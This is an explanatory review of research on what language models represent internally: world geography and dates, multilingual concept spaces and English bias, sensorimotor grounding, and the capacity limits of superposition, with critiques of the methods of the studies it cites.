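In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, represents real-world locations and dates. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. In the largest model, the probes reached an R² of 0.911 on places they hadn't trained on, accounting for about 91% of the variance in the coordinates. R² was 0.835 for the years historical figures died, but only 0.359 for locations within New York City, many of which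 are obscure.

A probe could score well at predicting locations even if the model's vectors encoded only which country each place is in, because the probe could learn each country's average coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time when training the probe. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location, so guessing would score 0.5. In the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out of training. The probe's predictions tended to be in the right direction but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model encodes location itself, since broader categories such as regions could produce the same result.

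In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) compared these results with a much simpler baseline: static word vectors, which summarise which words a word tends to appear with and are the same in every sentence. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Llama-2 did considerably better, but mostly because it got more places into the right country and more people into the right century. Neither Llama-2 nor the static vectors did well at ordering places within a country or people within a century. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which don't confuse people who share a name, matched the smallest Llama-2 model on year of death.

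Recording which words appear together is enough to recover half the variance in latitude and longitude, without processing the sentences themselves. This weakens the evidence from probes that Llama-2 has built a map, while strengthening the claim that text contains geography.

### Walks on a grid

Nobody knows exactly what a perfect predictor of text about real cities would have to encode. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies a world small enough that this can be calculated. A walker starts at (0, 0), moves one square left, right, up or down at each step, and must reach a fixed endpoint after exactly 20 steps. In one version it must return to the start, in another it must end at one of two points, and in a third it must return to the start while avoiding four blocked squares. Small transformers learned to predict the next move from up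 to eight previous moves. The rest of the walk depends only on the walker's position and the number of steps taken, not on the order of the earlier moves.

The models learned a simple way to compute this. Their first attention layer averages the moves so far. If Δᵢ is the i-th move and xₜ the position after t moves, then

(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ) / t = xₜ / t

After the moves right, right, up, the average move is (2/3, 1/3). The layer also encodes the number of steps, and multiplying the average by 3 gives the position (2, 1). In a regression, these quantities explained 86 to 99% of the variance in the vectors just after attention. These vectors were nearly the same in models trained on different versions of the task, and later layers turned them into predictions specific to each version.

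The blocked squares allow a stricter test. At (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), the walker can only go up or down, with the same probabilities at each, so telling these squares apart doesn't help a model predict the next move. The vectors distinguish them anyway. The paper attributes this to the architecture, because averaging makes position easy to compute whether or not it is useful for the next prediction. Recurrent networks, an older design that carries memory from step to step, predicted the moves equally well but mixed position with other information. Both designs therefore had to track the walker to predict well, but this didn't determine how they stored its position.

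### Smell, touch and movement

People write down where cities are, but they seldom describe what their legs do when they climb stairs. If text limits what models can learn, they should know less about bodily experience. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having four models rate about 4,442 English words on scales that thousands of people had used. Seven scales covered properties such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how strongly people experience the concept through a particular sense, and five measured how strongly they experience it by moving a particular part of the body.

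For each scale, Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no sign of lower agreement.

| Model | Training data | General (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
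| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models fell short of human agreement on every sensory and motor scale, but their ratings were not random. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports that GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with people's at 0.38 for how much a concept involves the feet and legs, and at about 0.9 for pleasantness.

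Training on images seems to help. The correlation rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4 on the visual scale, and from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easy a word is to picture. GPT-4 improved most on the scales most closely related to vision in people's ratings. This relationship explained 70% of the variation in its gains, but only 26% for Gemini compared with PaLM. But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than images, and OpenAI has not disclosed enough to separate the causes. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on text without images, performed comparably to GPT-4, so images can't be the only way to reach GPT-4's level.

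These ratings also may not measure grounding. Early prompts produced replies that the models had no body, so the researchers asked how much *human beings* experience each concept through a given sense. Someone without that sense could learn to answer this question, because it is about other people's experience. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that people born blind have colour concepts similar to those of sighted people. A low score could also reflect a usage limit, if a model encodes the relevant information but doesn't use it when producing a rating.

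### What an utterance leaves open

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, use information theory to prove a limit on recovering what a speaker means. Their example, from Wittgenstein, is a builder who shouts "Slab!" and means "Bring me the stone slab." They treat the intended meaning M, the utterance U and the context C as random variables. The context includes everything other than the current utterance, including the earlier conversation. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains once the utterance is known, in bits, is

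H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

The first term is the ambiguity that remains even in context, which they assume is usually small because people mostly understand each other. The second is what the context adds to the words. Suppose there are N possible meanings, and a decoder tries to recover the right one from any representation of the utterance, such as a model's internal vectors. Its probability p of being right satisfies

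p ≤ 1 − (H(M|U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(N − 1)

where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates uncertainty to the chance of error. For example, Mandarin speakers often leave out pronouns. If "Eaten yet?" could equally well be about "you", "he", "she" or "they", and these are the only possibilities, then H(M|U) is 2 bits and N is 4. The highest p that satisfies the inequality is 0.25, which is what guessing would achieve. A larger model or more training data can't improve on this, because a vector computed from the utterance can't contain more information about the meaning than the utterance does.

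The proof assumes that speaker and listener share the same context and exchange a single message. A second theorem covers continuous meanings such as colours, where the decoder only has to come within a distance ε of the right one. Its proof uses marked points at least 2ε apart and treats the task as finding the one nearest to the intended meaning. This step fails for some distributions of meanings. If meanings cluster midway between three marked points, a decoder can come within ε every time by guessing the middle, without identifying which marked point is nearest.

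Cheng and Cotterell tested the first theorem on 904,996 lines of Mandarin television subtitles, about a fifth of which lacked a pronoun. They estimated a ceiling of about 93% on accuracy at identifying the intended pronoun. Copying the pronoun when the line contained one, and otherwise guessing "I", was right 85% of the time. Decoders trained on the vectors of six language models did not do much better, even though three of the models had also been trained on images.

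The theorem is sound, but it supports less than the paper's title suggests. It applies equally to a person who reads one subtitle without having seen the programme. Because earlier conversation counts as context, the theorem concerns isolated utterances, whereas models train on long documents in which the surrounding text often makes clear who "they" are. The theorem therefore limits how well a model can interpret a particular message, but it does not establish how much a model can learn about the world from a large collection of documents.

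### Images, code and tools

The most capable models no longer train on text alone, so step 2 of the octopus argument no longer describes them. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from form combined with other data, to the extent that those data reflect what speakers intend. Captioned photographs link the word "coconut" to what coconuts look like, a link the octopus lacked, but they don't supply the smell. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* compares language to a codebook in which text contains the index but not the content of the entries, so a system loses whatever it cannot look up in its own perception.

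Running code provides the information missing from the Java example. A model that writes a program, executes it and reads the error message is still reading text, but that text depends on what the computer did. The model can also change the program and see the result, whereas the octopus could only listen until it cut the cable. Training on human feedback adds information about whether a reply was what the person wanted, which ordinary text rarely records.

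Even after all this training, Cheng and Cotterell's theorem still applies when the model receives only an ambiguous sentence. More context at the time of use helps, such as the earlier conversation or a photograph of the scene. The model can also ask who the speaker means, which the theorem doesn't cover because it assumes a single message.

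## Does the language of the training text shape a model's concepts?

Most large language models learn mainly from English text. When such a model answers a question in Estonian, it could draw on concepts it learned from Estonian text, English text, or both. Some think that the language people speak shapes their concepts, an idea called linguistic relativity. If this also holds for models, the mix of languages in the training text should affect the concepts they learn.

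### One set of concepts for many languages

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) examined Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese. They prompted it for the Chinese translation of a French word, such as "fleur", and applied the logit lens at every layer. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word for "flower" nor the English one had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word overtook it only near the end.

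Wendler and colleagues prefer the interpretation that the model's middle layers work in an abstract "concept space" that lies closer to English than to other languages, rather than that the model translates French into English and then English into Chinese. On this view, the vector for a flower represents the concept rather than the English word, but it points more towards the output layer's row for "flower" than towards the row for the Chinese character.

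The logit lens only reads vectors, so it can't show that a model uses concepts that several languages share. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do, using activation patching. For example, the researchers save a model's vectors for the Spanish word "molino" ("mill") while the model translates it, do the same for "mill" in other language pairs, and average the results. They then insert the average while the model translates the Estonian word "seelik" ("skirt") into French. If the model writes "moulin", French for "mill", the average encodes the concept without tying it to any of the languages it came from.

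They ran tests of this kind on 26 snapshots of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained on many languages. In the main condition, the source prompts involved neither English nor the two languages of the translation being changed. For most language pairs, the patched model produced the inserted concept at least as accurately as the unpatched model translated it, even early in training. When the output was Russian or Chinese, vectors from an English-only copying task worked no better than the averaged vectors, so the shared space isn't simply English. Some languages connect to it better than others, though, as patching improved accuracy most for English output, less for Chinese (3 to 4% of the training text) and least for Russian (2 to 3%).

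Some of the improvement came from a change of meaning. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The unpatched model translated it as "avocado", but with the averaged vector it wrote "attorney", which matched the dataset. Averaging over languages removes associations found in only one of them, so the experiment is good evidence that languages share the core of a concept, at least for nouns, but it provides little evidence about what each language adds.

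### Does the shared space lean towards English?

The answer depends partly on the probe. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied several probes to the same vectors in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The logit lens assigned a lot of probability to English, especially in the less multilingual models. Another probe, which did not use the output layer, learned which region of the vector space each language's text usually occupies, then estimated which region a given vector belonged to. It assigned less probability to English and more to the languages of the task. In Apertus, the most multilingual of the models, both probes assigned little probability to English.

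Bayazit and colleagues can't say which probe is right, because there is no independent record of what language a vector is "in". But the two results are compatible, because a vector can lie in the region typical of French text and still point most strongly towards an English token.

Interventions show more clearly when the English signal appears. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took sentences that Gemma 3 4B translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the vector at the prompt's last token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. When the good run was a translation into English, copying had almost no effect before layer 15 of 34. Between layers 15 and 16, the output switched to English. The result was the same whether the copied vector came from the same sentence, a different sentence or an average over many.

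Content began to transfer one layer later. On reading-comprehension questions that the model got wrong in one language and right in another, copying the vector from the successful run into the failed one gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. A vector from a different question left accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing. The model settled on a particular language other than English only around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order of stages in two other models.

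English therefore looks like a default output language that later layers can override. The signal at layer 16 carried no information about the sentence's meaning, since a vector from any sentence would have worked, so it doesn't show that the model's concepts are themselves English.

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) adds that a model can adopt the target language's grammar before its vocabulary. When Llama 3 8B translates "den roten Apfel" ("the red apple") from German into French, the middle layers favour the English word "apple" over "red". The noun comes first, as in French, but the word is still English. In most of the paper's patching tests, word order was also settled first, then language, then the concept. The logit lens found no English signal in mGPT, which was trained on a balanced mix of languages. This suggests that English dominates the middle layers because it dominates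 the training text, although mGPT is also much smaller than Llama 3 8B, with 1.3 billion parameters.

The paper also cites two earlier results that seem to conflict. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) improved models' performance by injecting English representations, which suggests that the models' shared representation space leans towards English. Harrasse and colleagues (2025) found that models develop shared representations largely regardless of the mix of languages in the training text. Both could be true if a shared space forms under almost any mix, and the mix determines how far that space leans towards one language.

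### Forty matched models

None of these experiments shows whether learning a second language changes the concepts a model learns from its first. Comparing existing models can't settle this either, because they differ in training text, size, vocabulary and random starting weights. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, therefore trained 40 models with the same vocabulary, each with 310 million parameters and 12 layers. The bilingual models trained alternately on English and one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

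Two separately trained models use different coordinates, so entry 17 of a vector in one has nothing to do with entry 17 in the other. Mukherjee and colleagues used 3,000 common English words to find the rotation that best lines up each pair of models. They then tested 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as white–red, rice–bread and individualism–collectivism. The position of a concept w along a contrast is

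a(w) = x(w) · u

where x(w) is the model's vector for the concept and u is a direction of length 1 that points from the model's vector for "white" to its vector for "red". If b(w) is the position in the other model, the disagreement between the two models on this contrast is

D = average of |a(w) − b(w)| over the 1,000 concepts

Suppose "wedding dress" is at 4 in the English-only model and at 7 in the bilingual one. It then contributes a disagreement of 3.

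Two English-only models also disagree if they start from different random weights, or *seeds*. Mukherjee and colleagues subtract this ordinary variation:

ΔD = D(English-only, bilingual) − average D(English-only, English-only with another seed)

A positive ΔD means that the bilingual model differs from the English-only model more than two English-only models usually differ from each other. The comparison had four versions. In two, both models trained on English for 1,500 steps (about 49 million tokens), and the bilingual model trained for another 1,500 steps on its second language. In the other two, both models trained for 3,000 steps, half of them in English for the bilingual model. The two models saw the same English documents in some versions and different ones in others. The table shows the median over the eight languages, measured on the layers' output vectors.

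| Held equal | English documents | Median ΔD | Average D between seeds | ΔD as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English steps | Same | 0.16 | 2.26 | 7% |
| English steps | Different | 0.18 | 2.26 | 8% |
| Total steps | Same | 0.53 | 3.20 | 17% |
| Total steps | Different | 0.32 | 3.20 | 10% |

Mukherjee and colleagues report a positive difference in all 32 comparisons, which would be surprising if the second language had no effect. However, the comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse English-only models. The effect is small. Changing the random seed moves English concepts far more than adding Chinese or French does, and in the first two rows ΔD is no larger than the spread among the seed comparisons (a standard deviation of 0.18). That spread is calculated from only three pairs of models, and each bilingual model has only one seed.

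The controls do not rule out differences in training as the cause of the results. When the amount of English is equal, the bilingual model has trained for twice as long, and when total training is equal, it has seen half as much English. Longer training could explain the first two rows, and less English the last two. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that neither difference can explain the results because the effect remains when either one is removed, but each comparison removes only one of them. Disagreement between seeds grew from 2.26 to 3.20 when training doubled, so unequal training could plausibly produce a gap of 0.16. Comparing an English-only model after 1,500 steps with another after 3,000 would show how much disagreement comes from unequal training alone.

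The rotation contributes less than the paper suggests. It turns x(w) and u together, so a(w) doesn't change. This is why the average ΔD was exactly 0.386 whether Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the rotation to the embeddings or to later vectors. The result therefore can't be an artefact of the rotation, but the match between the two fits adds no further evidence for it.

The disagreement was small at the input, largest in the middle layers and smaller again towards the end. Mukherjee and colleagues found the same pattern after rescaling all vectors to the same length. Logit lens and patching experiments have also located the shared concept space in the middle layers. If a model uses the same representations for several languages there, training on a second language could change its English concepts even though the English embeddings look much the same.

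Mukherjee and colleagues also emphasise that the bilingual effect is much larger in the layers' vectors (0.386 on average) than in the embeddings (0.014). Most of that contrast is a matter of scale, because the disagreement between seeds is also about twenty times larger in the layers' vectors. The effect is about 14% of that disagreement in the layers' vectors and 11% in the embeddings.

Even if the second language did cause the shift, the experiment doesn't show that the model learned that language's way of categorizing the world. As a control, Mukherjee and colleagues tested 100 plain physical words, including names of body parts. These shifted by 0.483, at least as much as the cultural concepts, which shifted by 0.386. The same concept could also move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on the second language. This might reflect the concept's associations in each language, or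 it might be chance. More seeds would help to decide between the two.

The researchers chose the 50 contrasts themselves and tested only one small architecture on less than 100 million tokens. They also didn't test behaviour. Nobody knows whether the shifts affect what these models write or would persist in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

### The same words in 81 languages

Instead of training new models, Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, compared languages within existing ones. They took 196 basic concepts, such as body parts, colours and numbers, and fed the words for them in 81 languages to mBERT and XLM-R, two older multilingual models. For each language they measured how similar every pair of concepts was. Is "hand" closer to "foot" than to "water", for example? They then compared how two languages rank all these pairs, using the distance

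d = 1 − ρ

where ρ is the rank correlation. A d of 0 means that two languages order the pairs identically, and 1 means that their orders are unrelated.

The average difference between languages was 0.91 in mBERT and 0.93 in XLM-R, which indicates almost no similarity. Languages agreed somewhat more on a "socio-cultural" group, which included numbers, colours and time, than on nature and motion (0.874 against 0.924 in mBERT). Less closely related languages differed more in every group. Languages that were geographically farther apart differed more in the socio-cultural group in both models, but distance had no consistent effect on the other groups.

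Much of the distance probably comes from the method, since speakers of different languages are unlikely to connect "hand", "foot" and "water" in almost unrelated ways. The models received each word without a sentence, and rare words in languages with little training text may have poor vectors. Wang, Qin and Liu also used the forms of words to estimate how closely two languages are related. Languages with similar word forms are likely to share tokens, which could make their vectors similar whatever their speakers think. Still, the difference between groups appeared in both models and remained when the concepts were grouped differently. Wang, Qin and Liu predict that human judgements will show it too, but they haven't tested this.

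### Habits of word order and grammar

Language could also affect how a model reasons with its concepts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Under the Shadow of Babel*, wrote 400 short causal chains in matching English and Chinese versions, such as "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads." They also reversed each chain to put the final effect first, an order they say is common in English but rare in Chinese. The model had to name the final effect.

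Qwen1.5-1.8B, a small Chinese model, was right on about 91% of the causal chains in both English and Chinese when the cause came first. Reversing the order reduced its accuracy to 88.5% in English and about 77% in Chinese. In the reversed Chinese sentences, it also gave too much attention to the opening phrase, as if that were still the cause. Treating the opening phrase as the cause is a plausible explanation for the errors, although attention weights alone don't show what produced them.

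The larger versions of Qwen1.5, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, did slightly better on reversed Chinese chains than on ordinary ones. Mistral-7B, from another developer, still lost 7 percentage points on reversed chains in Chinese and 2 in English. So the small model seems to have learned a shortcut from typical Chinese word order, one that a more capable model doesn't need.

Grammatical habits carried over from English are harder to get rid of. French speakers say "Je joue du violoncelle", literally "I play of the cello", and the word-for-word English version "Je joue le violoncelle" sounds wrong. Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *I play of the cello*, collected 5,583 such pairs between English and six other languages and tested 39 models. Each pair contains a natural sentence and one that copies the construction of another language. They scored each sentence S by

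(log p(S) − log p₁(S)) / |S|

where p(S) is the probability the model gives the sentence, p₁(S) is the probability expected from the frequencies of its words alone, and |S| is its length. A model fails if the copied construction gets the higher score.

The largest Gemma 4 model, before any chat training, failed on 5% of the English pairs. Its failure rate was 19% in French, 37% in Chinese, 46% in Japanese and 57% in Portuguese, which is worse than chance. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Models focused on another language did better in that language than in others, but nearly all still failed least often in English.

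English might be easier to judge, so Nakai and colleagues also compared Japanese sentences with constructions copied from different languages. Models had more trouble rejecting constructions copied from English than ones copied from German, Swedish, French, Portuguese or Chinese. This is good evidence that English has a particular influence, though the effect could come partly from clumsy translations of English in the models' Japanese training text.

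The failure rates may be too high. In many of the pairs that nearly every model got wrong, the English-style sentence adds a possessive, as in the Portuguese "Eu lavei meu rosto" ("I washed my face"), where speakers prefer "o rosto" ("the face"). Extra words that are easy to predict can raise a score averaged over the sentence's length, whichever language the construction comes from.

### Strong and weak relativity in models

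The strong form of linguistic relativity predicts that concepts learned in one language don't fit another. The patching experiments are evidence against this for common nouns, since a vector averaged over several languages can produce the right word in a language that wasn't among them. The English signal in the middle layers doesn't support the strong form, because later layers override it.

*Double Trouble* tentatively supports a weak form of the claim that training language shapes concepts, in which a second language slightly changes how a model arranges its English concepts. It doesn't support the more specific claim that concepts change where the two languages categorize things differently, since plain physical words changed as much as cultural ones. The causal chains support another weak form, in which a model gets used to processing information in a language's usual word order, a habit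 that better models overcome. The borrowed constructions show a stronger and more persistent influence, but on expression, as when a model prefers "my face" to "the face" in Portuguese without having a different concept of a face.

The 81-language comparison can't separate any of these, because it describes how one model encodes many languages and doesn't vary the training text. Comparing an English-only model with a Russian-only one would test the strong form more directly, but none of these studies did that.

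## How many concepts fit into a model's internal vectors?

A language model has to represent its concepts in vectors of fixed length. In Llama 2 7B, the residual stream at each position is a vector of 4,096 numbers, so at most 4,096 features can have directions at exact right angles to one another. Superposition allows small deviations from a right angle, which makes room for far more directions.

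### Counting nearly perpendicular directions

The overlap between two directions u and v, written as vectors of length 1, is the cosine of the angle between them, u · v. It is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. A set of directions is near-orthogonal with tolerance ε if every pair has a cosine between −ε and ε. For ε = 0.1, every angle is between about 84 and 96 degrees.

The simplest way to find such a set is to pick directions at random. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the standard argument. Flip a coin for each of a vector's d entries and set it to +1/√d or −1/√d. The cosine of two such vectors is the average of d independent values of +1 or −1, which is usually close to zero when d is large. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such an average strays, gives

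P(|u · v| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−ε²d/2)

N vectors form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair overlaps too much is less than

N² exp(−ε²d/2)

As long as this is no more than 1, some set of coin flips must produce N vectors without a bad pair. There is therefore room for at least about

N = exp(ε²d/4)

directions. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 10.24, which gives about 28,000 directions. Doubling ε to 0.2 quadruples the exponent and gives about 6 × 10¹⁷.

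The formula gives a guaranteed minimum, which is far below the true maximum when ε is small. At ε = 0.05 it guarantees only 13 directions, although 4,096 perpendicular ones exist. The Welch bound, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, limits how close to perpendicular all the directions can be. When N is much larger than d, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of at least about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for d = 4,096.

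### Interference

Overlapping directions make features harder to read. Suppose a model stores feature j with strength fⱼ along direction wⱼ, so that its vector is

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_N w_N

Reading feature i along its own direction gives

wᵢ · x = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ fⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)

The sum on the right is interference from the other features, and only active ones contribute because fⱼ is zero for the rest. If the overlaps are at most 0.1 and three other features are active at strength 1, the error is at most 0.3, and a threshold of one half still separates present features from absent ones. With ten others active, the error could reach 1, and an absent feature could look fully present.

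The errors usually partly cancel. For random directions, the typical error with k other features active is about √(k/d). At d = 4,096, that is 0.16 for 100 features and 0.5 for 1,000. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning few are active at once. Sparsity seems plausible for language, since a sentence about keys and a cabinet doesn't need features for Java syntax or the French Revolution.

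Garg and colleagues calculated how wide a vector must be for linear formulas to read every feature accurately, whichever k of the N features are active. They proved that a width proportional to k² log N is enough and that a much smaller width is not. Squaring the number of available features therefore only doubles the required width, while doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples it. A non-linear method that searches for the sparsest combination of features needs a width of only about k log(N/k). But each part of a transformer layer starts with a linear reading of the residual stream, so the k² result better describes what the next layer can use directly. That result covers the worst combination of features, and a model may need less width for typical text.

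Garg and colleagues also show that a model can store a feature along one direction and read it along another. A model could store "cat" and "happy" along overlapping directions and still read both perfectly if the reading direction for each is perpendicular to the storage direction of the other. Measuring the overlap between storage directions is therefore not enough to determine how much features interfere.

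### The toy models of 2022

Superposition became a central idea in interpretability through *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 report by researchers at Anthropic. They trained very small networks to compress a list of feature values f into a shorter vector h and then reconstruct the list:

h = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers varied how often each feature occurred and how heavily training penalised errors on it. After training, some features had a dimension to themselves, some shared dimensions and others were not represented at all. The directions of features that shared dimensions often formed regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons.

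Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other. The network stores h = f₁ − f₂, so a positive h means the first feature is present and a negative h means the second is. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the network reads both as absent. These two errors occur with probability p², so the network makes 2p² errors on average. If it instead stored only the first feature and always treated the second as absent, it would make p errors on average. For p = 0.01, sharing reduces the average from 0.01 to 0.0002, but for p above one half, sharing increases it.

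In this example, no linear formula can recover more than half the variance of either feature from h, however rare the features are. A linear probe could therefore score poorly on a feature that a ReLU recovers almost perfectly.

### Estimating the capacity of real models

To apply such formulas to a real model, researchers need to know how much overlap it tolerates. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, estimates this from the token embeddings. Guha calculates the cosine between every pair of embeddings and sets

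ε = μ + 2σ

where μ is the mean of these cosines and σ their standard deviation. The idea is that higher cosines mostly reflect real relationships, such as that between "cat" and "cats", while lower ones show how much accidental overlap the model accepts.

Guha examined dozens of open models, which fall into two classes. In one, ε is above 0.2 and the average cosine is well above zero, so the embeddings aren't close to perpendicular and the method doesn't apply. These models tend to be narrower, and nearly all use the same matrix for the embeddings and the output layer. In the other class, ε is below 0.1. Llama 2 7B, for example, has an ε of 0.0645.

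At that tolerance, the random-vector formula guarantees only about 70 directions. Guha also generated random sets, kept the best of 1,000 draws at each size, and estimated from these that about 277 directions would fit. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so Guha concludes that training packs directions more tightly than chance. To find out how tightly they can be packed, Guha used an optimiser to push up to 32,000 vectors apart in spaces of up to 4,096 dimensions. The results fit the formula

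N = d · exp(ε²d/C), with C ≈ 1.29

with an average error of about 8%. A version with three more adjustable constants fits slightly better and gives Llama 2 7B a capacity of about 40 million directions.

Guha cautions that extending this result from embeddings to features is a hypothesis. Embeddings are fixed, while features are active to different degrees in different contexts, and later layers may allow a different amount of overlap. The cut-off at μ + 2σ is a rule of thumb, and because ε appears in an exponent, a small error in ε can change the estimated capacity by orders of magnitude. The estimate also counts possible directions, not features the model has learned. Guha therefore considers it most useful for comparing models.

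Even the comparisons look doubtful. The figure of 40 million is more than a thousand times the largest number of vectors in the optimisation, and the simpler formula, which fits the same data nearly as well, gives about 2.2 billion for the same model. In the formula, ε is the largest overlap between any two vectors, but in the measurement it is a value that many pairs of embeddings exceed. Random vectors of this width would have a μ + 2σ of about 0.03 however many there were, so this statistic can't limit their number. Comparing 277 with 32,000 also doesn't show that training packs directions more tightly than chance. Among models of width 4,096, the estimates range from 1.8 million for Qwen 3 235B to 133 million for Mistral 7B, a far smaller model, which makes it doubtful that they measure how much each model can represent.

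### Computing is harder than storing

A model also has to compute its features. To recognise a French recipe, for example, a layer might combine "the text is in French" with "the text is about cooking" into a new feature that is active only when both are. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a limit on how many such combinations a network can compute.

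Their argument counts weight settings. Suppose that, with suitable weights, a network design can compute any ordered list of N combinations. It then needs a different weight setting for each list. N outputs alone can be ordered in N! ways, and it takes about N log₂ N bits to specify one of them. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights. If each weight carries a fixed number of bits and the network has only a few layers, then up to constant factors

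N ≤ n² / log n

For 4,096 neurons, this bound is on the order of a million combinations, whereas the number of features that n neurons can store grows exponentially with n. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that computes N combinations with about √N · log N neurons when few inputs are active at once, so the bound is nearly tight. The limit comes from the number of bits in the weights. By the same count, a model with 7 billion parameters at four bits each could compute arbitrary lists of up to about a billion combinations.

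A single regular task can require far fewer neurons than an arbitrary list of tasks. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, constructed a network that approximately computes all pairwise combinations of m features with about m^(2/3) neurons. Shi and colleagues estimate that this task requires about √m. Both figures leave out logarithmic factors, which can be very large. In a related construction, the width grows as (log₂ m)⁸, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

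It is less clear whether training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues describe three studies of small networks in which 50 neurons had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 rarely active inputs. In the first, the network did better than one that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the others, which seemed to show computation in superposition. A follow-up found that this advantage came from an accidental mixing of inputs in the task, and that it disappeared when the mixing was removed. The most recent study, which also left out the mixing, found that the result depended on how training penalised errors. With squared errors, the network learned to handle half the inputs and drop the rest. When errors were raised to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily, it used 5 to 7 neurons for each input, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. Training can therefore leave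 a network computing fewer features than its neurons allow, which is a limit on what the network learns rather than on what it can express.

### Features that need more than one direction

All these counts assume that each feature is a single direction, but some features take two dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that the vectors for months lie on a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as do those for weekdays. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use these circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

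Any circle can be described by two coordinates, so Engels and colleagues had to define when it counts as one feature rather than two. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be separable because knowing one doesn't help much in predicting the other. A circle can't be split this way because each coordinate restricts the other however the axes are rotated.

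Fewer two-dimensional features fit than one-dimensional ones, but their number can still grow exponentially with width. Pairing up nearly perpendicular directions gives half as many planes, and the largest overlap between planes is about twice that between the original directions.

But some points on such a circle may be meaningless. Engels and colleagues found that words like "early" and "late" moved a weekday's vector towards the previous or next day, as if the positions in between stood for times of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the weekday's vector around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant additions such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the vector halfway to the next day hardly changed the model's prediction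 of when a train would leave, but pushing it equally far in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one or two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also examined nearly 33,000 excerpts of web text and found that the vectors clustered around the seven days, with empty gaps between the clusters. The weekday circle therefore looks more like seven separate states arranged in calendar order, with the time of day stored elsewhere. Other curved features, such as the helix reported for numbers, need the same test before anyone assumes that every point on the curve has a meaning.

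### Concepts that move with context

A concept's vector also changes with its context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured this in 23 models from six families. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and into five others about such things as the word's sensory properties or a typical situation involving it. They subtracted each word's vector in the neutral prompt from its vector in another prompt to see how the context had moved it.

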